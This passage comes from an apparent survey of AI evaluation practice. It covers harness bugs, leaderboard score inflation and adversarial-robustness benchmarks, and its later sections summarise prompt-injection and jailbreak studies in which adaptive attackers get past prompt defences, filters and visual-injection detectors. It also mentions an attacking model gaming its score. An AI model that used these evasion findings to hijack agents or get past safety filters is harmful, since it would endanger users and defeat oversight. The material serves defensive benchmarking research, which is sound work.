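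The prompts also differed. HELM put the label "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's harness did the same, added the label "Choices:" before the options, and left out the opening sentence that named the subject. All three programs showed the model five worked examples first, though possibly in different orders.

Hugging Face did not change these choices one at a time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the 15 points. In the table, the scores for LLaMA 65B from HELM and the original code are 0.1 points apart, although the two differed both in the "Question:" label and in whether the model had to write its answer. Unless the two effects cancelled, neither choice mattered much for this model. The remaining possibilities are the scoring of complete answers and the other changes to the prompt. The scoring seems the more likely cause, because the probability of a whole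 passage is quite different from a preference among four letters. A user identified another possible cause in a post on the leaderboard's forum, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*. An older version of the harness split text into tokens incorrectly, and the user estimated that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average.

EleutherAI's contributors rewrote the MMLU test in lm-evaluation-harness to match the original scores, and Hugging Face began running all the models again. Hugging Face concluded that readers learn very little from the label "MMLU" without knowing the implementation, and that open, standardised harnesses are therefore invaluable. Both points seem right. Scores from before and after the rewrite are also not comparable, so readers need to know the harness's version as well as its name.

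A fault in a shared harness affects everyone who uses it. When Hugging Face rebuilt the leaderboard in 2024, it explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that the old test of school mathematics, GSM8K, had treated a colon as the end of an answer. Models that tended to explain their answers lost points as a result. The fault was the same for every model, so one repair could fix it. Some developers had also included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, another of the tests, in the data they used to tune their models. The leaderboard had covered more than 11,000 models by the time Hugging Face archived it.

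Stanford CRFM responded to the confusion over MMLU by running the test itself. Its *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) objected that model makers were reporting scores with non-standard prompts. The group used simple, uniform prompts and released every raw prompt and prediction with the scores, so a sceptical reader can look for errors without paying to run the models again.

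### Written rules, and agents on a shared harness

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, takes a stricter approach. Its consortium, now called MLCommons, has written rules for benchmark runs. In the main "closed" division, all entrants train an equivalent of the same reference model on the same data, and a separate "open" division accepts entries that change the model. The training score is the time a system takes to reach a set quality level. A simpler measure, such as examples processed per second, would reward shortcuts that speed up each step but leave the model worse.

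Training times vary by chance, so MLPerf's original rules asked for five runs on image tasks and ten on others, dropped the fastest and the slowest, and averaged the rest. Entrants submit their code and logs, and other entrants can examine them and object before publication. For the tests of finished models, all entrants use the same program to generate requests, and compliance tests check for tricks such as storing answers to repeated queries. The first round of those tests produced more than 600 results from 14 organisations. Because the entrants are commercial rivals, they have a motive to read each other's submissions closely, and academic jailbreak papers rarely get that kind of scrutiny.

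Tests of AI agents are harder to specify than hardware tests because the software around the model affects the result. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from a group at Princeton University, runs different agents on one evaluation harness and records each run's cost and accuracy. Its first large study covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the leaderboard's results on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can rerun the computations behind published papers. These results cover two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, each in two agent harnesses.

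| Agent harness | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($169) |
| Claude Code | 42.2% ($332) | 77.8% ($87) |

The older model scored higher with CORE-Agent, but the newer one, Opus 4.5, scored much higher with Claude Code. The test has only 45 tasks, so the first gap is just four tasks and could easily be chance, while the second is sixteen. Someone who had tested both models only with CORE-Agent would have greatly underestimated Opus 4.5 and paid nearly twice as much as with Claude Code. A shared evaluation harness did not remove this dependence on the agent harness, but it made the dependence visible because the test and scoring stayed the same while the agent changed.

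### Where harnesses break

Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 problem reports that users and developers had filed on GitHub for the 57 harnesses in their study. Of these, 16,560 concerned running evaluations. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 377 reports by hand, and a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the rest. The classifier agreed closely with the researchers' labels.

The largest share of problems, 41.4%, arose in the specification stage, where the harness loads the model, the test data and the judge. Many of these came from external systems, as when model providers changed service addresses, limited requests or rejected a login, or when datasets moved or changed format. Across all stages, the three most common causes were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs and outputs (17.2%). Errors in calculating scores made up only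 8.3%.

That 8.3% is still some 1,370 reports, and it probably understates the problem. A crash is obvious, but a wrong formula produces a plausible number, so it gets reported only if somebody becomes suspicious. Zhao and colleagues describe, for example, a function that should have measured how well a predicted region of an image overlaps the correct one. It ignored false positives, so it calculated a more lenient quantity, and nobody knew until a user compared it with another implementation. In lm-evaluation-harness, a test of social bias assumed that the "unknown" answers were always in certain positions, and it misclassified more than 8,000 answers on a dataset with a different layout. The harness also had two ways of running a model, and Llama 2 7B scored 0.615 on a trivia test with one and 0.070 with the other.

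Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) can quantify the uncertainty of a score. With the rest, users can't tell from the scores whether a two-point lead could be due to chance. Five harnesses can warn users when a score drops between runs, and 12 offer a ready-made container, which packages the harness with the exact versions of the software it needs.

These figures count reports but don't measure how serious each one was. The study covers only open-source projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), and popular projects attract more complaints. Less popular harnesses may well be worse because they have fewer users to catch mistakes.

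### Translating results into one format

If 57 harnesses already exist, researchers may not all switch to a new one. Batzner and colleagues instead convert the existing harnesses' results to a common format. Their project, Every Eval Ever, combines this format with a public database, which by May 2026 held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The team found 31 different reporting formats among its sources. Software automatically converts logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect (the UK AI Security Institute's harness).

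A record has five blocks of information:

- **Source:** who ran the evaluation, whether they also made the model, and whether the result comes from a run or was copied from a paper or leaderboard.
- **Model:** its exact name, and the service or local software that ran it.
- **Configuration:** settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of a response.
- **Results:** the scores, whether higher or lower is better, and any measure of uncertainty.
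- **Individual items:** the prompt, response and score for each question, in an optional separate file.

Few of these fields are required. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results, and the database marks the many fields that are missing. About 71% of the evaluation runs came from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, and papers seldom give settings in machine-readable form. Averaged over the 31 formats, 96% of records link to a source for the benchmark, but only 23% give the temperature, 27% the service that ran the model and 30% the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate. Counted over all rows, the service is missing or unknown in 98%. Leaving out the service matters for security too, since Evertz's team got very different attack success rates from two suppliers' copies of the same model.

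The database keeps both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores as valid records, each with the name of its harness. Batzner and colleagues do not decide which score is correct. They also never edit an accepted record. A correction becomes a new record that points to the old one, so earlier analyses can still be repeated.

With results in one format, the team could look for differences that a shared label had hidden. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. The formula is

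perplexity = e^(L ÷ N)

where L is the model's total prediction error on the text and N is the text's length. One common script counts the length in tokens, while lm-evaluation-harness counts it in words or bytes. For Llama 2 7B, the same total error gave 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A reader who took the first number from one paper and the second from another might conclude that compression had ruined the model.

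They also reran three older models on fourteen of HELM's benchmarks and compared each answer with Stanford's published one. In one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, both runs had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but none of the questions matched. HELM picks questions at random from a table with a fixed seed, which should give the same selection every time, but an update to a widely used data library had changed the order of the table's rows. In another benchmark, Stanford's records for the model Pythia contained only empty answers and scores of zero, because each answer had begun with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop. On a third, about 92% of the scores agreed, which is roughly what the benchmark's random sampling would produce.

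The average scores alone would have shown that something differed but given little hint of why. Even the individual answers in the common format were not always enough, and the team had to search HELM's own files and code to find out which service had originally run Pythia. Converting results to a common format also doesn't remove the differences between harnesses, so LLaMA 65B still has two scores. But the team estimates that rerunning everything in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many users only need to know which results they should not compare.

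### The best of 27

The errors described so far were unintentional, but Chatbot Arena, for a time the most influential ranking of language models, gave companies a way to raise their scores on purpose. Visitors to its site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

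Choosing the best of several noisy scores raises the result even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with error margins of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what those margins imply, the expected best score is about 6 points too high with two copies, 15 with ten and 20 with 27. Real versions differ, so selection can raise the score further. Two candidates for another model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Singh's team also simulated the gain, but the simulation is a weaker guide than the live test because their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

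Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' prompts, because its models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. To find out whether the data helps, they tuned a model with and without it. When Arena data made up 70% of the tuning mixture, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons on a test related to the Arena, up from 23.5% with none, but it gained little on other tasks.

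Several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the team began the study after noticing that visitors rarely saw one of Cohere's models. They recommend that the operators publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of versions at, for example, three at a time. They also recommend sampling and removing open and proprietary models on the same terms, and listing every removal. The site had officially retired 47 models, but the team found that another policy had cut the traffic of 205 to almost nothing without any announcement.

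The operators, LMArena, rejected the charge of unfairness. They replied that any company was free to submit more versions, that scores for unreleased models would be of little use to people who cannot try them, and that the simulation was flawed. The first reply addresses equal treatment but not the statistical problem. If every company submitted 27 versions and published one score, every score would be too high. Fresh votes after release can remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from choosing the version that best suited the Arena's voters. Readers need to know how many versions were tried for the same reason that readers of a jailbreak paper need to know K, the number of attempts.

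### When the test has an opponent

Much of this experience applies to security with little change. A jailbreak benchmark needs a fixed, numbered version of its harness at least as much as MMLU did. The disputed scores for LLaMA 65B differed by about 15 points, while changing the description that Hong's team passed to one jailbreak judge moved the attack success rate by 84 points. Saved responses are as useful for finding a faulty judge as they were for finding Pythia's empty answers. A team that tries 27 versions of a defence against a public list of attacks and publishes the best gets an inflated result, as a company could on Chatbot Arena.

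Harness bugs are more dangerous in security research because they often make results look better. Pythia's empty answers scored zero, and LLaMA's low score surprised enough people that somebody investigated. In a jailbreak test, an empty answer usually counts as a refusal, so a dropped connection or a misplaced stop signal makes the system look safer. A team whose defence has just scored well has little reason to look for a bug. A security harness should count failed runs separately from refusals. It should also include some requests that the undefended model is known to answer, since a rate near zero on those would show that the test was broken.

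The hidden test set works less well in AI security. DARPA's recordings stayed the same as speech recognisers improved, and keeping them secret protected against the main threat, which was that competitors might memorise the answers. An attacker, however, can study a defence after its release and write a new attack. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr's team broke might also have done well on a secret set of attacks like those in their original papers. Even RobustBench, a leaderboard for defences against adversarial images and AI security's closest equivalent to a common task, has this problem.

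Averages are also less informative in AI security. A speech recogniser that gets 95% of words right is useful even if it always gets the same few names wrong, because its users do not choose their words to make it fail. An attacker who finds a prompt that always works can keep using it. The average over a list of requests describes the risk from somebody who picks from that list at random, which attackers have little reason to do.

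DARPA also made all its competitors share their methods, so each round started from the best methods from the previous one. Security researchers benefit from openness in the same way, but a published list of working jailbreaks also lets a developer block those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The attack success rate then falls without the system becoming much safer. GSM8K had a milder version of this problem once developers had tuned their models on it. Keeping the prompts secret is an awkward remedy, since other teams need them to compare results.

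The narrowing that Koch and Peterson describe could also do more harm in AI security. Deep learning crowded out other methods, but it kept improving on the tasks that the benchmarks measured, and those tasks were useful. If researchers tune their defences to one popular collection of attacks, real attackers can use others. A common task for security would therefore need a referee who attacks each entry as well as running it on hidden data, and the score would depend partly on the referee's skill, budget and patience.

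## Can a fixed test measure security when attackers adapt?

A benchmark makes results comparable by giving every system the same test. But security depends on the strongest attack that the threat model allows, and the strongest attack on one defence is rarely the strongest on another. A fixed list of attacks therefore measures only how well a system resists those particular attacks.

Let A stand for every attack that the threat model permits, and T for the attacks that a tester actually tries. Then

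measured rate = best success rate in T ≤ best success rate in A = true rate

Apart from errors by the judge, a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, so comparing the rates for two defences doesn't establish which is more secure. If the measured rates are 5% and 10%, untried attacks might still succeed 90% of the time against the first defence and 12% against the second.

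### How defences for image classifiers kept breaking

For image classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every permitted alteration. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that computing this exactly is intractable, so testers run attacks and measure the share of images the model still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes it too high.

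Most of these attacks follow the model's gradient, which shows how its error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Some defences made the gradient zero or random. This stopped the attacks, but the model still misclassified the same images, and an attacker could find them by working around the altered gradient. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many defences with high scores against fixed attacks broke under attacks designed for them. Carlini and others published a checklist for robustness papers in 2019, and more authors began to attack their own defences adaptively. Even so, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo* that researchers broke thirteen defences in 2020 whose authors had already run adaptive tests. Those tests may have fallen short partly because a team that breaks its own defence has little to publish.

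AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks in a fixed order, so researchers testing their own defence don't choose the attacks. Three use the gradient in different ways, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. None of them needs tuning, so a tester can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

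Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The first attack changes the label on 300 of them, the next on 40 of the remaining 600, the third on 5 more and Square Attack on 1 more. Robust accuracy is then (900 − 346) ÷ 1,000, or 55.4%. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, averaged over attacks instead, which raises a model's score for resisting weak attacks that a real attacker would not use.

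### How RobustBench scores and corrects an entry

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker knows everything about the model and can change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, about eight times the change in the panda picture.

The leaderboard accepts only defences that have usable gradients, give the same answer each time they see the same image, and do not run an optimisation of their own while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without being much more robust, and testing them properly requires an attack built by hand. Croce and colleagues chose to cover fewer defences so that the scores would be more reliable, and they acknowledge that this can bias the leaderboard.

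RobustBench entrants must describe their method in a public paper and give the organisers the trained model, though they need not release it publicly. The organisers then run AutoAttack on the model. They also accept results from anyone who finds a stronger attack, and a separate leaderboard column lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. An older project, RobustML, relied entirely on outside attacks and received too few, whereas RobustBench has the AutoAttack result even if no one submits a stronger attack.

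The software also warns the organisers when its own result looks doubtful. Square Attack uses less information about the model than the three gradient attacks, so it should rarely succeed where they fail. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, the software flags the entry. In the invented example, it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the software would not flag the entry.

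Stronger attacks have lowered several scores:

| Entry | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model by Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Xiao's team had reported 52.4%, so AutoAttack's result of 18.50% had already removed most of the error. Square Attack had done far better than the gradient attacks on this model, which gave Croce and colleagues the idea for the flag. They lowered the figure to 7.40% by starting Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one.

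The two MeanSparse corrections are smaller but changed which model ranked first. MeanSparse adds a processing step to someone else's trained model. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, its AutoAttack score would have put it ahead of the underlying model, which has 73.71%, but an attack adapted to the extra step put it 0.6 points behind. The same thing happened on the list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the underlying model has 42.66%.

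The leaderboard records real progress. The best entry in March 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the 2024 leader reached 73.71% with help from 300 million synthetic training images. Entries near the top in 2021 all refined one idea, which was to train the model on adversarial images regenerated throughout training. A newcomer could use the table to choose which of several thousand papers to build on.

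Progress then seems to have stopped, at least on this list. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on it, all published between 2018 and 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 leader first. That model labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and an attacker can still flip about a fifth of those correct answers. Researchers may have turned to language models or been put off by the cost of further gains, but the table doesn't show which.

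Results from a standard attack may not be comparable when authors run it themselves. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and used a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's, a difference almost as large as the 0.6-point gap between the top two CIFAR-10 entries.

### Is the standard attack the right one?

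RobustBench measures resistance to one narrow kind of attack, and its critics doubt that this kind matters in practice. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the permitted alterations are so strong that simple software can spot them. They attacked an ordinary classifier and added a detector that looks for traces of tampering in an image's frequencies. Their measure counts only the attacks that get past both:

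success under detection = attack success rate × share of altered images that the detector misses

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the classifier every time, but one version of the detector caught every altered image, so the attack's success rate under detection was 0%. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, still succeeded 53% and 43% of the time under detection. AutoAttack was also easier to detect on larger images. On a shrunken version of the ImageNet dataset, its success rate under detection fell from 11% at 32 pixels across to about 4% at 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that scores on tiny images may not carry over to real applications, and that such a severe benchmark might hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

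The experiment is weaker than it looks because its attacks were static, and none tried to evade the detector. Nasr and colleagues point out that attackers had shown in 2017 how to fool a classifier and its detector together. The choice of classifier also favoured the older attacks. It had not been trained to resist adversarial images, so tiny changes were enough to fool it, and an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change is harder to detect than one that makes the largest change allowed.

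The broader complaint about realism is still valid. An attacker might fool a camera by putting a sticker on a road sign, for example, which is outside the rules of this test. Croce and colleagues had already conceded much of this complaint. They call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient" and write that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. They defend the measure partly on other grounds, such as its use in research on how models learn. A high rank on RobustBench is evidence about training methods, and a security team would need a separate argument to apply that result to a product.

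Test results also depend on the quality of the attack software. A poor attack makes every defence look better, so an error in it has the same effect as the harness bugs that turn failed runs into refusals. Researchers used to test new attacks mostly on two well-known models. According to Croce and colleagues, the best attacks on one of these differed by only 0.03 or 0.04 points. AttackBench (2025) therefore ranks the attacks instead of the defences. It compares each implementation's speed and how close it comes to the best result achieved by any of them, across a range of models and limits on alteration. The standard is still only the best attack known so far, but researchers can at least avoid an implementation that others clearly beat.

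### Why there is no AutoAttack for language models

AutoAttack works because an algorithm that needs little compute can alter pixels better than people can. With text, people have done better than algorithms. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, which makes the gradient a good guide, but a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Nasr and colleagues describe the existing automated attacks on language models as slow, compute-intensive and routinely worse than skilled people. Many papers have responded by reusing old lists of prompts or running a general-purpose attack with little compute. Nasr's team considers this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

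In October 2025, they retested twelve defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model on known attacks, four filter the text with a separate detector, and two look for signs that the model has obeyed hidden instructions. The attacks used gradients, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, automated search, or people. For each defence, the team ran only the attack that seemed most likely to work. A real attacker would do the same, but this makes it impossible to separate the strength of a defence from the choice of attack.

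Some of the defences had low attack success rates on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for testing prompt injection on agents. For two that rely on instructions in the prompt, the rates were as low as 1% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks but above 95% against automated search. For MetaSecAlign, a retrained model, the rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with search. Search also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard.

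The attacker's knowledge also affected the results. MELON, which runs the model a second time and compares its actions, failed in 76% of cases against an attacker who knew nothing about how it worked and in 95% against one who had the paper and the code. The two figures are correct for different threat models.

For the human part of the study, the team set 40 challenges and offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40. On a subset where the team also ran its automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time. This comparison favours the people because a challenge counted as beaten if any one of more than 500 participants beat it, so the two rates again use different values of K. The result still matters to a defender, who would also face many attackers and would lose if one of them got through.

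Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. Automated attackers are optimised to raise a score, and in one case the attacking model raised its score in a way that had no bearing on how robust the defence was. A judge that works well on a fixed list of responses may therefore fail in a benchmark with an adaptive attacker, because the attacker also searches for the judge's mistakes.

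The study supports the conclusion that the near-zero attack success rates in the original papers were almost no evidence of security against a capable attacker. Given the team's warning about comparing defences, the study's rates of 71% for PIGuard and 96% for MetaSecAlign do not show that PIGuard is better. Detectors may still be worth using, because a filter can stop careless or unsophisticated attackers.

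### Putting the attacker inside the benchmark

In 2026 several teams tried to make adaptive testing repeatable. AutoDojo, the benchmark from Ma and colleagues, keeps AgentDojo's tasks but replaces its fixed injection with one that a language model revises for each target. The attacking model gets six rounds and is told only how often each version worked, not which defence it faces. Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo against ten defences and five models, with 389 attack cases for each pairing of defence and model.

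AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only one of 389 cases (0.3%). With any defence added to that model, even one that did nothing, the attack success rate on this test would be close to zero. As developers train models to resist a fixed list of attacks, the list eventually becomes useless for distinguishing good defences from ineffective ones. AutoDojo also had little success against this model, at 1.8%. The model may be robust, or six rounds from this attacker may be too few, and the benchmark can't be used to determine which.

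A defence can have a larger measurable effect on GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model. The table gives results for seven of the ten defences. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
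| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard ties for first place among the seven defences under the fixed attack but ranks sixth under AutoDojo. PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter try to recognise malicious text, and an attacker can keep rewording text until it passes. The other four restrict what the agent may do or where the details of an action may come from, so rewording helps much less. Several of the researchers behind AutoDojo also worked on ROPE, one of these four, which is a reason to have someone else attack it.

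CaMeL's zeros for attack success should be read alongside the last column, because an agent that finishes only a quarter of its ordinary work gives an attacker less to hijack. In an earlier study that tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a second set of tasks, no attacks succeeded, but CaMeL also completed none of the work.

AutoDojo sometimes scores below the fixed attack, for example when there is no defence. Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what revision adds, so they did not let AutoDojo return any of the existing attacks it started from. A real attacker could use either an existing attack or a revised one, whichever works better. The higher of the two rates in each row is therefore the better estimate of the risk, though it is still only a lower bound.

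The averages also don't show which tasks are dangerous. PIGuard's rate was 17.3% when the user specified exactly what to do, but 54.2% when the user let the text the agent read determine its actions, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases, and one of AgentDyn's three groups of tasks did not show the pattern. Still, a benchmark made mostly of precise requests would probably make such a filter look more secure than it is.

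Ma and colleagues ran each test once and reported no margins of error, so the half-point difference for Progent can't be distinguished from chance, but PIGuard's rise from zero to 28% is much too large to be explained by chance.

Adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the size of the gap is harder to establish. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

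But the two averages come from different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive ones, which cost more to run, on a "vulnerable subset" of 40. A rate of 21.7% on 420 cases is about 91 successes, more than twice the size of the subset, so the fixed attacks might also have scored well above 21.7% on those 40. Some of the 20-point gap could therefore reflect easier cases. Easier cases can't explain all of the results, though. A fixed attack that succeeds in 2% of 420 cases has at most eight successes, which would be 20% of the subset even if they all fell within it, and He and colleagues report adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defences with low rates under fixed attacks.

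He's team also proposes a defence, which limited six adaptive attacks to average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. This is better evidence than a low score on a fixed list of attacks, but there was similar evidence for the thirteen image defences in 2020.

An average success rate under adaptive attack can give the wrong impression of what adaptation did. AdaptiveVPI, from *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026), tests agents that use websites on pages with deceptive pop-ups. An attacking model revised each page for up to ten rounds against each defence. An attack counted only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence raised an alarm. On average, the adaptive attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time against agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% against agents that also receive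 a list of the page's buttons and links.

The benchmark's fixed pages already succeeded against most of the defences. Averaging the published attack success rates across defences gives about 78% and 81% for the two kinds of agent. Several of the detectors never raised an alarm, so there was nothing to evade. Adaptation mattered for the few defences that had seemed to work. Against SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, the fixed pages succeeded 24.3% and 15.9% of the time, while the revised pages succeeded 78.3% and 80.6% of the time.

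Changing the fixed test had an even larger effect on another detector. WARD-2B stopped every attack from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, whose pop-ups display the malicious request openly. On Zhang's fixed pages, which hide the request, the attack success rates were 91.5% and 87.0%. No attacker had yet adapted to WARD-2B; the new benchmark included hidden requests, which the old one left out.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, and both rates fell to zero. But its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other. The retrained detector would top a leaderboard that used these attack pages and didn't measure utility, but few people would want to browse with so many false alarms.

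### What each kind of test can support

All of these tests are more informative when the attacker succeeds. One verified success shows that a defence can fail, regardless of who found it or how long that took. A failed attempt shows only that this attacker failed, so the value of a low attack success rate as evidence of security depends on how good the attacker was.

A fixed suite of attacks can show that a defence stops those attacks on that version of the system. It takes few resources to run, anyone can repeat it exactly, and a developer can run it after every update to see whether old weaknesses have returned. FAR.AI, a research organisation, excludes adaptive attacks from its shared jailbreak benchmark, and a suite of that kind can serve as a minimum that every defence should pass. Its results should be reported beside the undefended system's score, as the Claude Haiku 4.5 example shows.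 Passing the suite does not justify calling a defence "robust", and rankings of defences that score near zero are mostly noise.

An automated attacker supports a claim of the form "this attacker, with this much information and this budget, succeeded in 28% of cases". Every part of that sentence matters, as the published rates for PIGuard show:

| Attacker | Rate against PIGuard |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 0.0% |
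| Best earlier automated attack, same budget as AutoDojo | 18.1% |
| AutoDojo, 2 rounds | 26.0% |
| AutoDojo, 6 rounds | 28.0% |
| AutoDojo, 12 rounds | 30.8% |
| Search by Nasr and colleagues | 71% |

The last row used different tasks and gave the attacker the detector's confidence scores, so the jump to 71% is not all due to a better search. The AutoDojo rows come from one setup, and the rate was still rising at 12 rounds. A benchmark could report the rate at each number of rounds to distinguish a defence that holds at 2 rounds but fails at 12 from one whose rate stays flat.

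The attack budget also includes the choice of attacking model. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 28.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 24.9% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. If a company withdraws the attacking model, nobody can repeat the test exactly, and if a stronger model replaces it, old scores look better than they should. More information does not always strengthen an attack. When Ma and colleagues told the attacking model why each attempt had failed, its success rate fell to 23.4%.

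An attack can also test some defences harder than others, even with the same budget for each. At equal budgets, AutoDojo was the strongest of five automated attacks on most defences, but another attack did better against DRIFT. A leaderboard that used only AutoDojo would have made DRIFT look more secure relative to the other defences than it was. Running several attacks and keeping the highest success rate for each defence, much as AutoAttack keeps the worst case for each image, reduces this bias. Developers will still tune their defences to any attack that becomes standard, and Nasr and colleagues ask them not to treat these attacks as a target. AutoDojo is partly protected because it generates new attacks against each defence, though developers could still tune a defence to the patterns its attacking model tends to produce.

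Human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system, currently supports the strongest claims about language model security. If 500 people with money at stake and full knowledge of a defence had failed to break it, that would be better evidence than any result in this section. It would still be evidence only about those people, that prize and those weeks, and few academic groups can pay for such a competition. Nasr and colleagues suggest a cheaper practice, in which authors spend time attacking their own defence by hand and then release it in a form that others can easily attack.

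RobustBench combines these methods in one record. A standard attack gives each defence a starting score, and anyone who finds a better attack can lower it. A similar record for language models would list the attack success rate under a fixed suite, the rate under an automated attacker with its budget, and the highest rate anyone has achieved, with the date. The defended systems would have to remain available for new attacks. RobustBench's entrants submit their trained models, so MeanSparse was still available when someone devised a better attack on it.

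## What parts does a shared security harness need?

RobustBench can run one standard attack on every entry because all its entries are image classifiers, with the same kind of input and output. Tests of language models can differ in their tools, attacker, defence and judge, and each of these can change the attack success rate. No existing harness holds all four constant. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, cover jailbreaks, AgentDojo covers prompt injection, and Inspect runs many kinds of tests and keeps records of them.

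### The system under test

A run starts by loading a model, and the product name may not identify the version, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the old name. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the upgrade. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the upgraded model as much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor.

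A shared harness also needs to specify the text around the request. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) specifies the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the chat template (the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's). If a harness leaves these open, two teams can send the same harmful request to the same model and still give it different input.

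A harness can store a copy of an open model, but for a hosted model it can only record which version it tested. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models from six providers. It lists each model's exact identifier, the access dates and the number of samples, and bases its analysis on frozen logs. If a provider withdraws one of those models, other researchers can still check the analysis, though they can't repeat the run.

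### Tasks and environment

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each has user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. The harness pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, so the 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks give

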